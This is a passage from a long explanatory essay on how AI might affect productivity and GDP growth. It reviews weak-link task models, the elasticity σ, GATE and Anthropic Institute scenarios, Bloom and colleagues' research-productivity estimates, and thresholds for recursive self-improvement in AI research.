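The 87% figure depends heavily on σ, however. It is 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, where anything above 100% means that TFP would have fallen without automation. The figure depends even more on ChatGPT's dates. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated pace, baseline growth could have been as high as 1.1% a year, and automation would account for almost none of past growth. Jones and Tonetti call the dating exercise "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency. They label their numbers preliminary, and the numbers have already changed a lot. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Markus' Academy's February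 2026 summary of a talk they gave on an earlier version, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as fast with no new tasks to use them on, which Jones and Tonetti concede is unlikely.

### Two simulations

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti include a feedback loop in which new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set λ at 1 and β at 3 in the idea production function and assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose "via introspection".

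The first simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving at the pace recorded for private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, equivalent to TFP growth of about 1.5%. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. Whether machines will eventually do every task hardly matters during this century. Jones and Tonetti run one version where they do, one where 3% of tasks always need a person, and one in between, and the three paths look the same for about 75 years.

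The second simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their annual improvement outpaced people's by 9.5 percentage points instead of 3.6. Growth per person starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. If they do, growth eventually falls back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

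Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion notably slow, since it takes about 40 years. But the simulation starts in 2020, and the American economy has not been growing at 4.2% per person since then. If the whole economy began today to behave like the computer industry, the explosion would come about 40 years from now, in the mid-2060s. The growth before the explosion also matters more for a TFP forecast than the explosion itself. Income growth of 5% per person corresponds to TFP growth of 3%, and the second simulation reaches that rate within its first ten years.

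The two simulations are meant as extremes, and their results differ enormously. Nearly all of the difference comes from how fast machines improve, which the weak-links argument doesn't determine.

### How much depends on σ

The best evidence on σ is indirect and comes from research on how easily firms replace labour with capital. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues surveyed that research and found an average elasticity of 0.3. More recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits for σ, because a firm can respond to expensive labour by using more of what machines already produce or by giving machines new tasks. The estimates include both responses, while σ covers only the first.

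They also point out that the share of business income going to computers and related equipment fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen sharply as its price collapsed. This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for the computers of the past 25 years. It doesn't show that σ will be the same for machines that can do a far wider range of work, and the figures predate most of the spending on AI data centres.

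Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, use 0.5 in their scenarios. They trace that number to a 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

The difference between 0.3 and 0.5 sounds technical, but it can decide whether growth eventually explodes. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the strength of the feedback in their model:

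feedback strength ≈ (human improvement + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ initial GDP growth

Growth explodes if the formula gives 1 or more. For private business, human improvement is 0.5%, the automation rate is 1.7% and initial GDP growth is 3%. At a σ of 0.3, the formula gives 0.98 and the full model gives 0.95. Growth then falls just short of exploding, and income growth in the model climbs over centuries towards 19% a year. At a σ of 0.1, the formula gives about 0.8, and long-run growth is only 4%. At the 0.5 that Charles Jones uses in his other paper, the formula gives 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even under business as usual. Nobody has measured σ precisely enough to choose between these outcomes. The slow pace over the next few decades is a more robust result than the long-run outcome, though it too depends on the assumed speed of automation.

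### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Critics of the weak-links argument mostly accept that bottlenecks exist and expect AI to remove them sooner. For Davidson and colleagues, too, the outcome turns on whether automation advances fast enough, and the equations of Jones and Tonetti give an idea of how fast that is. As long as machines get cheap enough to keep labour's share of income steady, growth in output per person is roughly:

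−0.1% + automation rate ÷ (1−σ)

The first term is baseline growth. The second arises because people whose tasks are automated can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which are the weak links. Historically, machines have taken over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which gives growth of 2.3% if σ is 0.3. For growth of 5%, and so TFP growth of about 3%, that rate would have to rise to 3.6%. The automated share of tasks would then rise from 81% to 87% in ten years, compared with 84% at the historical pace. If AI took over half of people's remaining tasks within ten years, growth would be nearly 10%.

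An economy with many weak links can still grow several times faster than today's if the number of weak links falls quickly. Growth depends on the proportion of the remaining tasks that machines take over, so the last tasks matter a great deal. Going from 80% automated to 90% halves the tasks that remain, which raises output by the same proportion as going from zero to 50%.

AI has contributed little to this race so far. Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026 imply that AI was involved in about 1.4% of people's work after about two years of wide use. That is well below 1.7% a year, and it includes a lot of work where AI only helps. In their extreme scenario, AI does 30% of people's work by the start of 2030, or about 6% a year on average. The economy in that scenario gains less from this than the formula above suggests, because AI is not cheap enough to keep labour's share from falling.

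Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, disputes Jones's timing more than his reasoning. It cites his fastest scenario as 13% growth by 2040, up from the March version of the paper. The post predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives reasons why growth might accelerate faster than the Jones–Tonetti model predicts. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, inventors have a strong incentive to work on bottlenecks, because that is where they can make the most money. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so better AI can't speed up AI research in particular. And its parameters come from decades of data that include little of the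 AI progress of the past few years.

The point about incentives is the strongest of these. A task that holds up the whole economy commands a high price, so whoever automates it could earn a fortune. But incentives help only if it is possible to develop the technology. Automating nursing or building repairs would have been lucrative for decades, and people still do most of that work.

Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms can accumulate like machines but employ like people. The model already covers much of this, because its machines can do any task they are good enough at. Digital workers would matter by making machines good enough at many more tasks, which again means a faster automation rate.

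Another doubt is that the list of tasks stays fixed from 1950 onwards. Jones and Tonetti defend this by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks, such as tilling soil with a satellite-guided tractor. Adding new tasks to their equations could reduce output, since each one is another potential weak link. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and say it gave many of the same predictions. Firms can also drop tasks by redesigning a product so that it no longer needs a difficult step, which would ease bottlenecks even if no machine could do that step. But new technology can also create work for people, as new scientific instruments often have, so it is unclear in which direction a changing list would shift the result.

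### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory doesn't rule out growth of 10% or more, but they argue that GDP would grow that fast only if five conditions held at once. Firms would have to automate quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on whatever has been automated, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, personal services and scarce physical goods. Somebody would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest enough to produce it. AI would have to avoid causing cyberattacks that destroy much of the value it creates. And AI would have to automate research and so bring explosive technological progress.

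The first two conditions require AI to overcome bottlenecks fast enough that they don't hold back growth. The third and fourth could fail even in an economy without bottlenecks.

Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in fifteen years grows 4.7% a year, which is within their baseline of 4% to 5% for GDP growth. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. They expect most readers to find a doubling in fifteen years ambitious enough, and they have bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The exercise is a useful check on careless predictions of double-digit growth, but it relies on people's sense of what is plausible, which they formed in an economy growing 2% a year.

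Requiring five conditions to hold together almost guarantees that double-digit growth will look unlikely. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 17%. But the conditions aren't independent. AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate a lot of other work, and fast automation gives firms a reason to invest.

It is also unclear whether the fifth condition is necessary. Growth reaches double digits in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario with almost no contribution from faster research. Moll and Imas themselves say that a modified version of Solow's textbook model can produce a short-term explosion in growth simply by letting capital replace labour.

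## The case that growth will come from automating ordinary work, not research

Machines that replace workers could raise growth even if inventors worked no faster. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that this will be AI's main economic effect. They calculate that formal research has produced only about a fifth of past growth in American labour productivity. They also think research jobs are harder to automate than they look, so an AI capable of doing them could already do most other jobs.

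They accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. But they claim that the same technology would add more by doing everyone else's work.

### How much of past growth came from research

Erdil and Barnett estimate that research accounted for about 21% of the growth in American labour productivity from 1988 to 2022. Labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year over that period and TFP about 0.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which attributes 0.2 points of the TFP growth to privately funded research. For public research, Erdil and Barnett use an estimate from *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), in which Fieldhouse and Mertens studied how productivity responded to large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies. Fieldhouse and Mertens concluded that government-funded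 research accounts for a quarter of TFP growth, or another 0.2 points, which brings the total for research to 0.4 of the 1.9 points. In the latest version of their paper, they lower the quarter to a fifth, which would reduce research's share of labour productivity growth only to 19%.

The arithmetic is right, but research's share of growth depends on the denominator. The same 0.4 points is half of TFP growth. Dividing by labour productivity growth makes research look less important because about half of that growth is capital deepening, some of which happens only because research has raised output. By the usual conversion, 0.4 points of TFP growth eventually adds 0.67 points to growth in output per worker, about a third of the total. That estimate still excludes what companies earn on their own research, which the bureau counts as a contribution from capital.

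Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the remaining TFP growth to better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. Some of this also depends on research, since people can't get better at making a product until someone has invented it. But they are right that TFP varies between places and periods for many reasons besides research.

They also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as 1% more research does. They calculate that even if research explained all TFP growth, labour would still have twice the effect.

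This shows that automating all work would be worth more than automating all research, but not where a limited number of machine workers would do the most good. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so 1% more labour adds far more work than 1% more research. The same amount of extra work would raise output roughly four times as much in research as in the economy generally on Erdil and Barnett's preferred estimate, and ten times as much on the other. But the gain from research takes years to arrive, and most of it goes to people other than the company that paid. Erdil and Barnett expect companies to use AI where they can earn money from it, and their figures support that prediction better than they support a low value for research.

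### Whether ordinary jobs go first

Erdil and Barnett argue that research involves less pure reasoning than it seems to, which makes it a less obvious job for AI. They took a government list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that six, such as writing journal articles and grant applications, require only abstract reasoning, a category that included writing and coding. Only one of the five most important tasks fell into that category. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and found that a lot of research takes physical work or the ability to manage a long project.

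Proponents of this view conclude that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. This is plausible for laboratory science but less convincing for AI research, where nearly all the work happens on a computer and the companies building the models know the job better than they know any other.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that a shortage of computing power could limit AI research, because researchers need it for experiments and more ideas may not make up for too few chips. Computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that one depends on the other. They calculate that if the elasticity of substitution between research effort and computing power were 0.7, as one study found for labour and capital in manufacturing, a software-only explosion would stop before software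 became ten times as efficient. They describe the evidence as low quality and don't rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

In Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition, full automation of goods and services contributes 1 to the total and research outside AI only 0.54, which fits Erdil and Barnett's ranking. But within AI research, software contributes 1 and chips contribute 5. If those two numbers are even roughly right, AI research matters more than ordinary work.

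When Barnett posted the article on the forum LessWrong, readers raised other objections. One argued that past growth understates what automated research could do, because research has depended on humans, who can think hard for only a few hours a day and take about 28 years to become scientists. The same reader expected companies to automate research early, even if it is hard, because it is so valuable. In their view, money spent on automating one narrow task could instead go towards 100,000 artificial researchers, who could then automate 100,000 tasks.

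Another reader asked whether curing all disease wouldn't be worth more than automating ordinary jobs. Barnett replied that technological progress needs much more than formal research. People also have to build the infrastructure and tools for experiments, and then put the results to use. Automating this work would speed up progress too. The reply is reasonable, but it makes faster technological progress part of the case for broad automation, which narrows the disagreement.

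So far, AI has taken over research faster than ordinary work, at least inside AI companies, which favors critics of this view. By Anthropic's own count, AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, compared with involvement in about 1.4% of work across the economy. The figures measure different things, and an AI company is hardly typical of research, but the gap is very large.

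### Growth from machines that build machines

More machines normally bring diminishing returns because each one needs people to work with it. Trammell and Korinek consider what happens when machines can do the people's work as well. In the simplest case, output is:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, A is how much each machine produces, and B is how much each worker produces. Twice as many machines now produce twice as much, with or without more workers.

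Suppose $100 worth of machines produces $60 of output a year. If people invest a quarter of that, they buy $15 of new machines, while $5 worth wears out. The stock grows to $110, and next year it produces 10% more. Growth continues at 10% a year although nobody has invented anything. Once machines produce nearly everything, capital's share of income is close to 1 and the growth-accounting equation becomes:

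10% output growth = 0% TFP growth + (1 × 10% capital growth)

All of the growth is capital deepening. Statisticians would report an economy growing several times faster than today's with no TFP growth whatsoever.

Land and natural resources would limit this process, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek therefore add a fixed factor that receives 5% of income, leaving capital with 95% once labour's share has become negligible. In steady growth, output then grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by 0.05, so TFP growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20%. In the growth accounts, 19 of those 20 percentage points would come from capital and one from TFP. In their version of today's economy, where capital receives a third of income, the same TFP growth would raise output per person by only 1.5% a year.

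Growth could take a very long time to reach its eventual rate of 20%. In Korinek and colleagues' figures, today's economy produces about $29 of output a year for every $100 of capital. If machines could produce that $29 without any people, and society still invested a quarter of it, growth would start at about 3% a year and take about a century to reach 10%. If every $100 of machines produced $60 a year instead, growth would pass 10% immediately.

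Fast growth from accumulation therefore requires cheap machines or a much higher rate of investment. Machines get cheaper largely through research, so the two explanations of growth are harder to separate than Erdil and Barnett suggest. But Trammell and Korinek point out that even if robots never improve, a robot that costs too much to replace anyone today becomes worth buying once wages rise far enough.

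Automating research without automating production raises growth less in their framework. If λ/β is one third, an estimate they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, long-run growth in technology rises from a third of population growth to half of it. With population growth of 0.5% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.17% to 0.25% a year. They expect a temporary burst of much faster growth first, as capital moves into research. They note that this burst could bring forward the invention of machines able to do everything else.

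Korinek and Suh (2024), as summarised in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), simulated an economy in which machines take over every task within 20 years. Output growth reached about 18% a year, close to the 20% in the land example, while wages fell by about 85%.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, models the route to that kind of economy. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. Automation raises output, which pays for more investment. Tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit output.

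Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires automating 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth can be this fast under partial automation partly because workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If everyone doing 30% of the work moved to the other 70%, each remaining task would have 43% more labour.

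Potlogea and Ho then added three assumptions to the model to slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks.

In GATE, AI can speed up research only on chips and AI software. The input to that research is money, so AI contributes only by raising the economic output that pays for it. The model has no separate role for AI systems that do the research themselves, and Potlogea and Ho say it can't produce a software intelligence explosion of the kind usually described.

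GATE also leaves out all TFP growth unrelated to AI and doesn't report a TFP figure, so its results don't show how much of the growth would come from TFP. Official statistics would attribute some of it to TFP, because they would count better chips partly as higher productivity in the chip industry. But GATE's 20% growth isn't a forecast for TFP, and multiplying it by 0.6 wouldn't produce one, because that conversion assumes a stable labour share.

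GATE's timing is not credible. In its standard version, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The model also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had committed to their Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho take this gap as some evidence that the world underinvests in AI, but they allow that investors may see problems the model misses. GATE is more useful for showing that weak links don't necessarily prevent fast growth when investment is enormous.

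### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues report TFP in their three scenarios for 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the scenarios, and Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's economic promise because it sells AI. The equations are mostly standard, and outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, though Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse the conclusions. The largest results come from assumptions about AI that nobody can check yet.

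| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| TFP growth as a share of GDP growth | 50% | 50% | 43% | 47% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |

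These are growth rates for the last year of each scenario. In the extreme scenario, TFP growth averages only about 3% from 2024 to 2030 but reaches 7.3% by the end.

TFP therefore accounts for about half of growth in this model, compared with a twentieth in the example with land. TFP's share is larger here because AI lowers the cost of each task it does, which counts as a TFP gain in growth accounting whether or not it leads to new inventions. Each gain raises the level of TFP only once, so growth stays high only while AI keeps spreading or improving.

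AI can also speed up research in this model, but only by raising GDP, which increases the research budget. Even in the extreme scenario, faster growth in ideas accounts for only about 0.2 of the 6.3 percentage points that AI adds to annual TFP growth.

In the model, GDP can also change a lot while TFP barely changes. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how easily the economy can add capital. GDP was 21% above its path without AI when capital was scarce, and 43% above it when investors would supply any amount at today's rate of return. By the model's formula, the TFP gain is about 13% in both cases, because it depends on how much AI cuts costs and hardly at all on how many machines firms then buy. For the same reason, replacing workers with AI raises TFP as much as using AI to help them, provided the savings are equal, but replacing them raises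 GDP more because it requires more capital.

The model doesn't show that research hardly matters, because Korinek and colleagues chose how capable AI becomes in each scenario instead of deriving it from research. Any gains from AI improving itself are therefore already in the assumptions. If the extreme scenario requires such self-improvement, as Anthropic expects, AI could transform ordinary office work only after automated research had made it good enough. According to Anthropic, some economists who read the draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

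The model leaves out advances in robotics, so the 38% of workers outside office and professional jobs keep all their tasks. That makes its estimates too low if robots improve quickly. The model also leaves out limits on demand, which could make its estimates too high. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates what the economy could produce, but not whether anyone could afford to buy it. In the extreme scenario, 18% of the workers who started in office and professional jobs are unemployed, and total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, although GDP is a third higher. The owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. If they didn't spend or invest enough of it, some of the new machines would stand idle, and GDP and measured TFP would be lower than the model predicts.

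## Whether ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can help

If AI makes research much more productive, how long TFP growth stays high depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find. The parameter β measures that rate, and the usual estimates come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They found that US research effort had risen greatly while growth had not, so each researcher now contributes far less to growth than before.

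### Measuring research productivity

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of college graduates, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. For the whole economy, they count spending on R&D, software and other intellectual property as research spending. They measure technology growth as TFP growth, after adding back the contribution of R&D that the Bureau of Labor Statistics credits to capital.

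Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the growing number of researchers accounts for the rest. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

A national average could hide what happens in individual fields, so Bloom and colleagues also studied several of them. For computer chips, they added up R&D spending at more than 35 companies, counting spending by conglomerates such as IBM in proportion to the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. Chip density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. For crops, they compared yields per acre with public and private research on seeds and crop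 protection. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that this took almost 24 times as many researchers for corn and soybeans, and six to ten times as many for cotton and wheat.

The table gives the working paper's results. Ranges come from using two different measures of research effort.

| Field | Measure of progress | Change in research productivity per year | β |
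| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | TFP | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | −9.9% to −6.2% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | −7.3% to −4.4% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | Yield per acre | −6.1% to −3.3% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | Yield per acre | −3.4% to +1.3% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | Number approved | −3.5% | – |
| Cancer | Years of life saved | −5.7% to −0.6% | – |
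| Heart disease | Years of life saved | −7.2% to −3.7% | – |

The medical results are the least reliable. Research productivity for cancer barely fell if research effort is measured by the number of scientific papers, but it halved every 12 years if effort is measured by the number of clinical trials.

### From research productivity to β

With λ at 1, the idea production function implies that research productivity is proportional to 1 ÷ A^β, so each 1% advance in technology lowers research productivity by β%. β is therefore the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For chips, that is 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2. For the economy, where TFP on this measure grew about 1.5% a year, it is a little over 3. The working paper gives 3.4, which Bloom and colleagues lowered to 3.1 in the published version.

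Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, despite the much lower β for chips, because chips improved so much more. Each doubling of chip density made the next one only 15% harder (2^0.2), while each doubling of TFP makes further growth nearly nine times as hard (2^3.1). But chip density doubled more than twenty times in the period Bloom and colleagues studied, whereas TFP has not quite doubled twice since the 1930s. They think companies kept adding chip researchers because so many industries wanted better chips.

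β also depends on the units of progress. A chip with ten times as many transistors isn't ten times as useful, and if usefulness rose only with the cube root of density, β for chips would be 0.6. The gap with the economy doesn't come only from counting transistors, however. In their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues used the semiconductor industry's own TFP instead and got about 0.3.

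The appendix also tests the pay figures. More people go to college than in the 1930s, so today's average graduate may be less able, and the pay of equally able researchers may have risen faster than the average suggests. Research effort would then have grown more slowly than estimated. Adjusting for this in two different ways reduces β for the economy to 2.5 or 2.6.

### Objections to the estimates

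In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Research productivity has fallen 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but it has risen about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also point out that Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages for chips and crops but in added years of life for medicine. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* likewise finds exponential growth an odd baseline.

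Bloom and colleagues concede in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That question is the relevant one for forecasting TFP growth, which is a percentage rate, so the objection weakens the paper's title more than its use here.

Guzey and colleagues also reject TFP as a measure of innovation. TFP does include much besides innovation, but correcting the measure wouldn't necessarily improve the outlook. β would double if ideas produced only half of measured TFP growth, and halve if the statistics missed half of all progress.

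Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues assume that ideas translate one for one into growth, so they attribute any shortfall in growth to a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues separately examined how R&D leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents as a measure of ideas and census records of all American firms with employees. Between 1977 and 2017, patents per dollar of R&D fell among listed companies but rose across all firms. A firm that spent 1% more on R&D got 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more at the end. Firms with more patents also saw their labour productivity grow faster, and this relationship did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents did not explain declined.

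Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms may seek more of them for the same amount of invention, and some ideas are never patented. Fort and colleagues partly address this by showing that patents per R&D dollar also rose when they counted only breakthroughs or weighted patents by citations. If regulation or weaker competition caused the missing growth, β is too high and AI research would raise TFP by more than the standard figures imply. But Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. In that case, a β of about 3 could still be a fair guide, because those benefits are how a discovery raises productivity beyond the firm that made it.

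Another explanation, from the economists Ekerdt and Wu, is more encouraging for AI. As research expands, it draws in people less suited to it, which lowers the average researcher's output. Copies of an AI program would all be equally suited to research, so adding more of them would not lower the average in this way.

### A tenfold jump in research effort

Suppose β is 3.1, λ is 1 and TFP grows 1% a year, which requires research effort to grow 3.1% a year. Suppose AI then multiplies research effort by ten overnight, and effort goes back to growing 3.1% a year.

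| Years after the jump | TFP growth per year | TFP compared with its old path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | the same |
| 5 | 4.4% | +31% |
| 10 | 2.9% | +48% |
| 20 | 1.9% | +70% |
| 50 | 1.2% | +96% |
| Eventually | 1% | +110% |

Multiplying research effort by ten initially multiplies TFP growth by ten, but growth then slows as ideas get harder to find. Once TFP is 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been, ideas are about ten times (2.1^3.1) as hard to find, which cancels the extra effort.

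This is a level effect, but a very large one. TFP growth would average about 5% a year over the first decade, far higher than in any decade on record, and would stay above 2% for nearly twenty years.

The initial jump in growth depends heavily on λ, which the historical data don't determine. If λ were 0.75, growth would start at 5.6% instead of 10%. The same data would then imply a β about a quarter lower, so growth after ten years would still be 2.9% and the eventual gain would still be 110%.

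Even a λ of 0.75 may be too high for a sudden surge in researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a project can use only so many researchers at any given time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. Better tools for dividing up the work, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would raise the limit. Trammell thinks these tools have historically kept pace with the supply of researchers, but they might not if AI multiplied that supply very quickly. In the earlier example, growth would then start below 10% and fade more slowly, because researchers would take longer to use up the easier ideas.

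### What could keep research effort growing

If β is 3.1, then to keep TFP growth at 3%, research effort must grow 9.3% a year, more than twice as fast as it has grown on average since the 1930s. More computing power and better AI could make research effort grow that fast.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds a year. If the same efficiency gains applied to running models, the machine workforce could grow about tenfold a year. If machines did 5% of research tasks outside AI, and their work could make up for a shortage of human work, growth in the machine workforce alone would increase research effort by about 12% a year (10^0.05 = 1.12), more than enough to sustain TFP growth of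 3%.

However, computing power can't keep growing at this rate. Ten years of such growth would multiply capacity about 150,000-fold, and no economy could pay for that unless chips became vastly cheaper. With a fixed number of chips, efficiency gains of threefold a year would still add nearly 6% a year to research effort. But AI companies achieved those gains while their staff and computing power were also growing two- to threefold a year. When that expansion slows, software progress will probably slow too, unless AI can improve itself enough to make up for the slower growth in staff and computing power.

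### How much AI has to help AI research

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much help would be enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The calculation follows an improvement once around the loop:

1. Software becomes 1% more efficient. Judging by how scores have risen with computing power, this raises the index by 0.065 points.
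2. The better AI makes research more productive, by an amount that nobody has measured well.
3. The extra research improves software again. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort makes software about 1% more efficient.

Progress accelerates if the second improvement is larger than the first. This requires a gain of 0.065 points on the index to raise research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

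The actual effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

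Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The figure comes from engineers' reports about their own work, and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may well add more per point. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues also put current gains below the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

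Even below the threshold, AI can speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, each 1% improvement in software leads to a further improvement of just under 0.6%, then about a third of a per cent, and so on, for a total of more than 2%. AI would more than double the progress from people's own work, but progress would still slow if that work stopped growing. The calculation leaves out the extra chips that revenue from better AI would pay for, which would make acceleration easier.

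### Why the threshold is uncertain

The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, and the next table shows the threshold for each if research effort still triples every year.

| Annual gain in software efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
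| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point exceeds the threshold of 7%. The estimates differ partly because the lower ones cover only a model's initial training, while the two highest cover the whole process. The tenfold estimate is also recent, and if research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than 7%.

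In the three areas of AI research behind Chan and colleagues' calculation, 1% more effort makes software 1.2% to 1.9% more efficient. The threshold would then be 13% at the low end of that range and 8% at the high end.

A deeper problem is that AI companies have added researchers and computing power at similar rates, so we can't tell from the data which one produced the progress. Suppose researchers produced all of it and AI then replaced them. Doubling the software's efficiency would double the amount of research, and progress would continue at a steady rate. Now suppose researchers contributed a third, roughly their salaries' share of development costs, and experiments on chips contributed the rest. Doubling the number of machine researchers without adding chips would then raise research effort by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or 26%, and progress would fade. Both cases are equally consistent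 with a history in which staff, chips and efficiency all tripled each year.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to separate the two in earlier work using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't set off an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows yet whether small experiments would be informative enough.

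AI companies could answer much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. There is no public data on how much they spend on running those systems.

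AI might also pass the threshold only for a while, because some parts of AI development have natural limits. For example, if a piece of code already gets half the theoretical maximum out of a chip, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that end when the parts of the process AI can't improve begin to hold back the rest.

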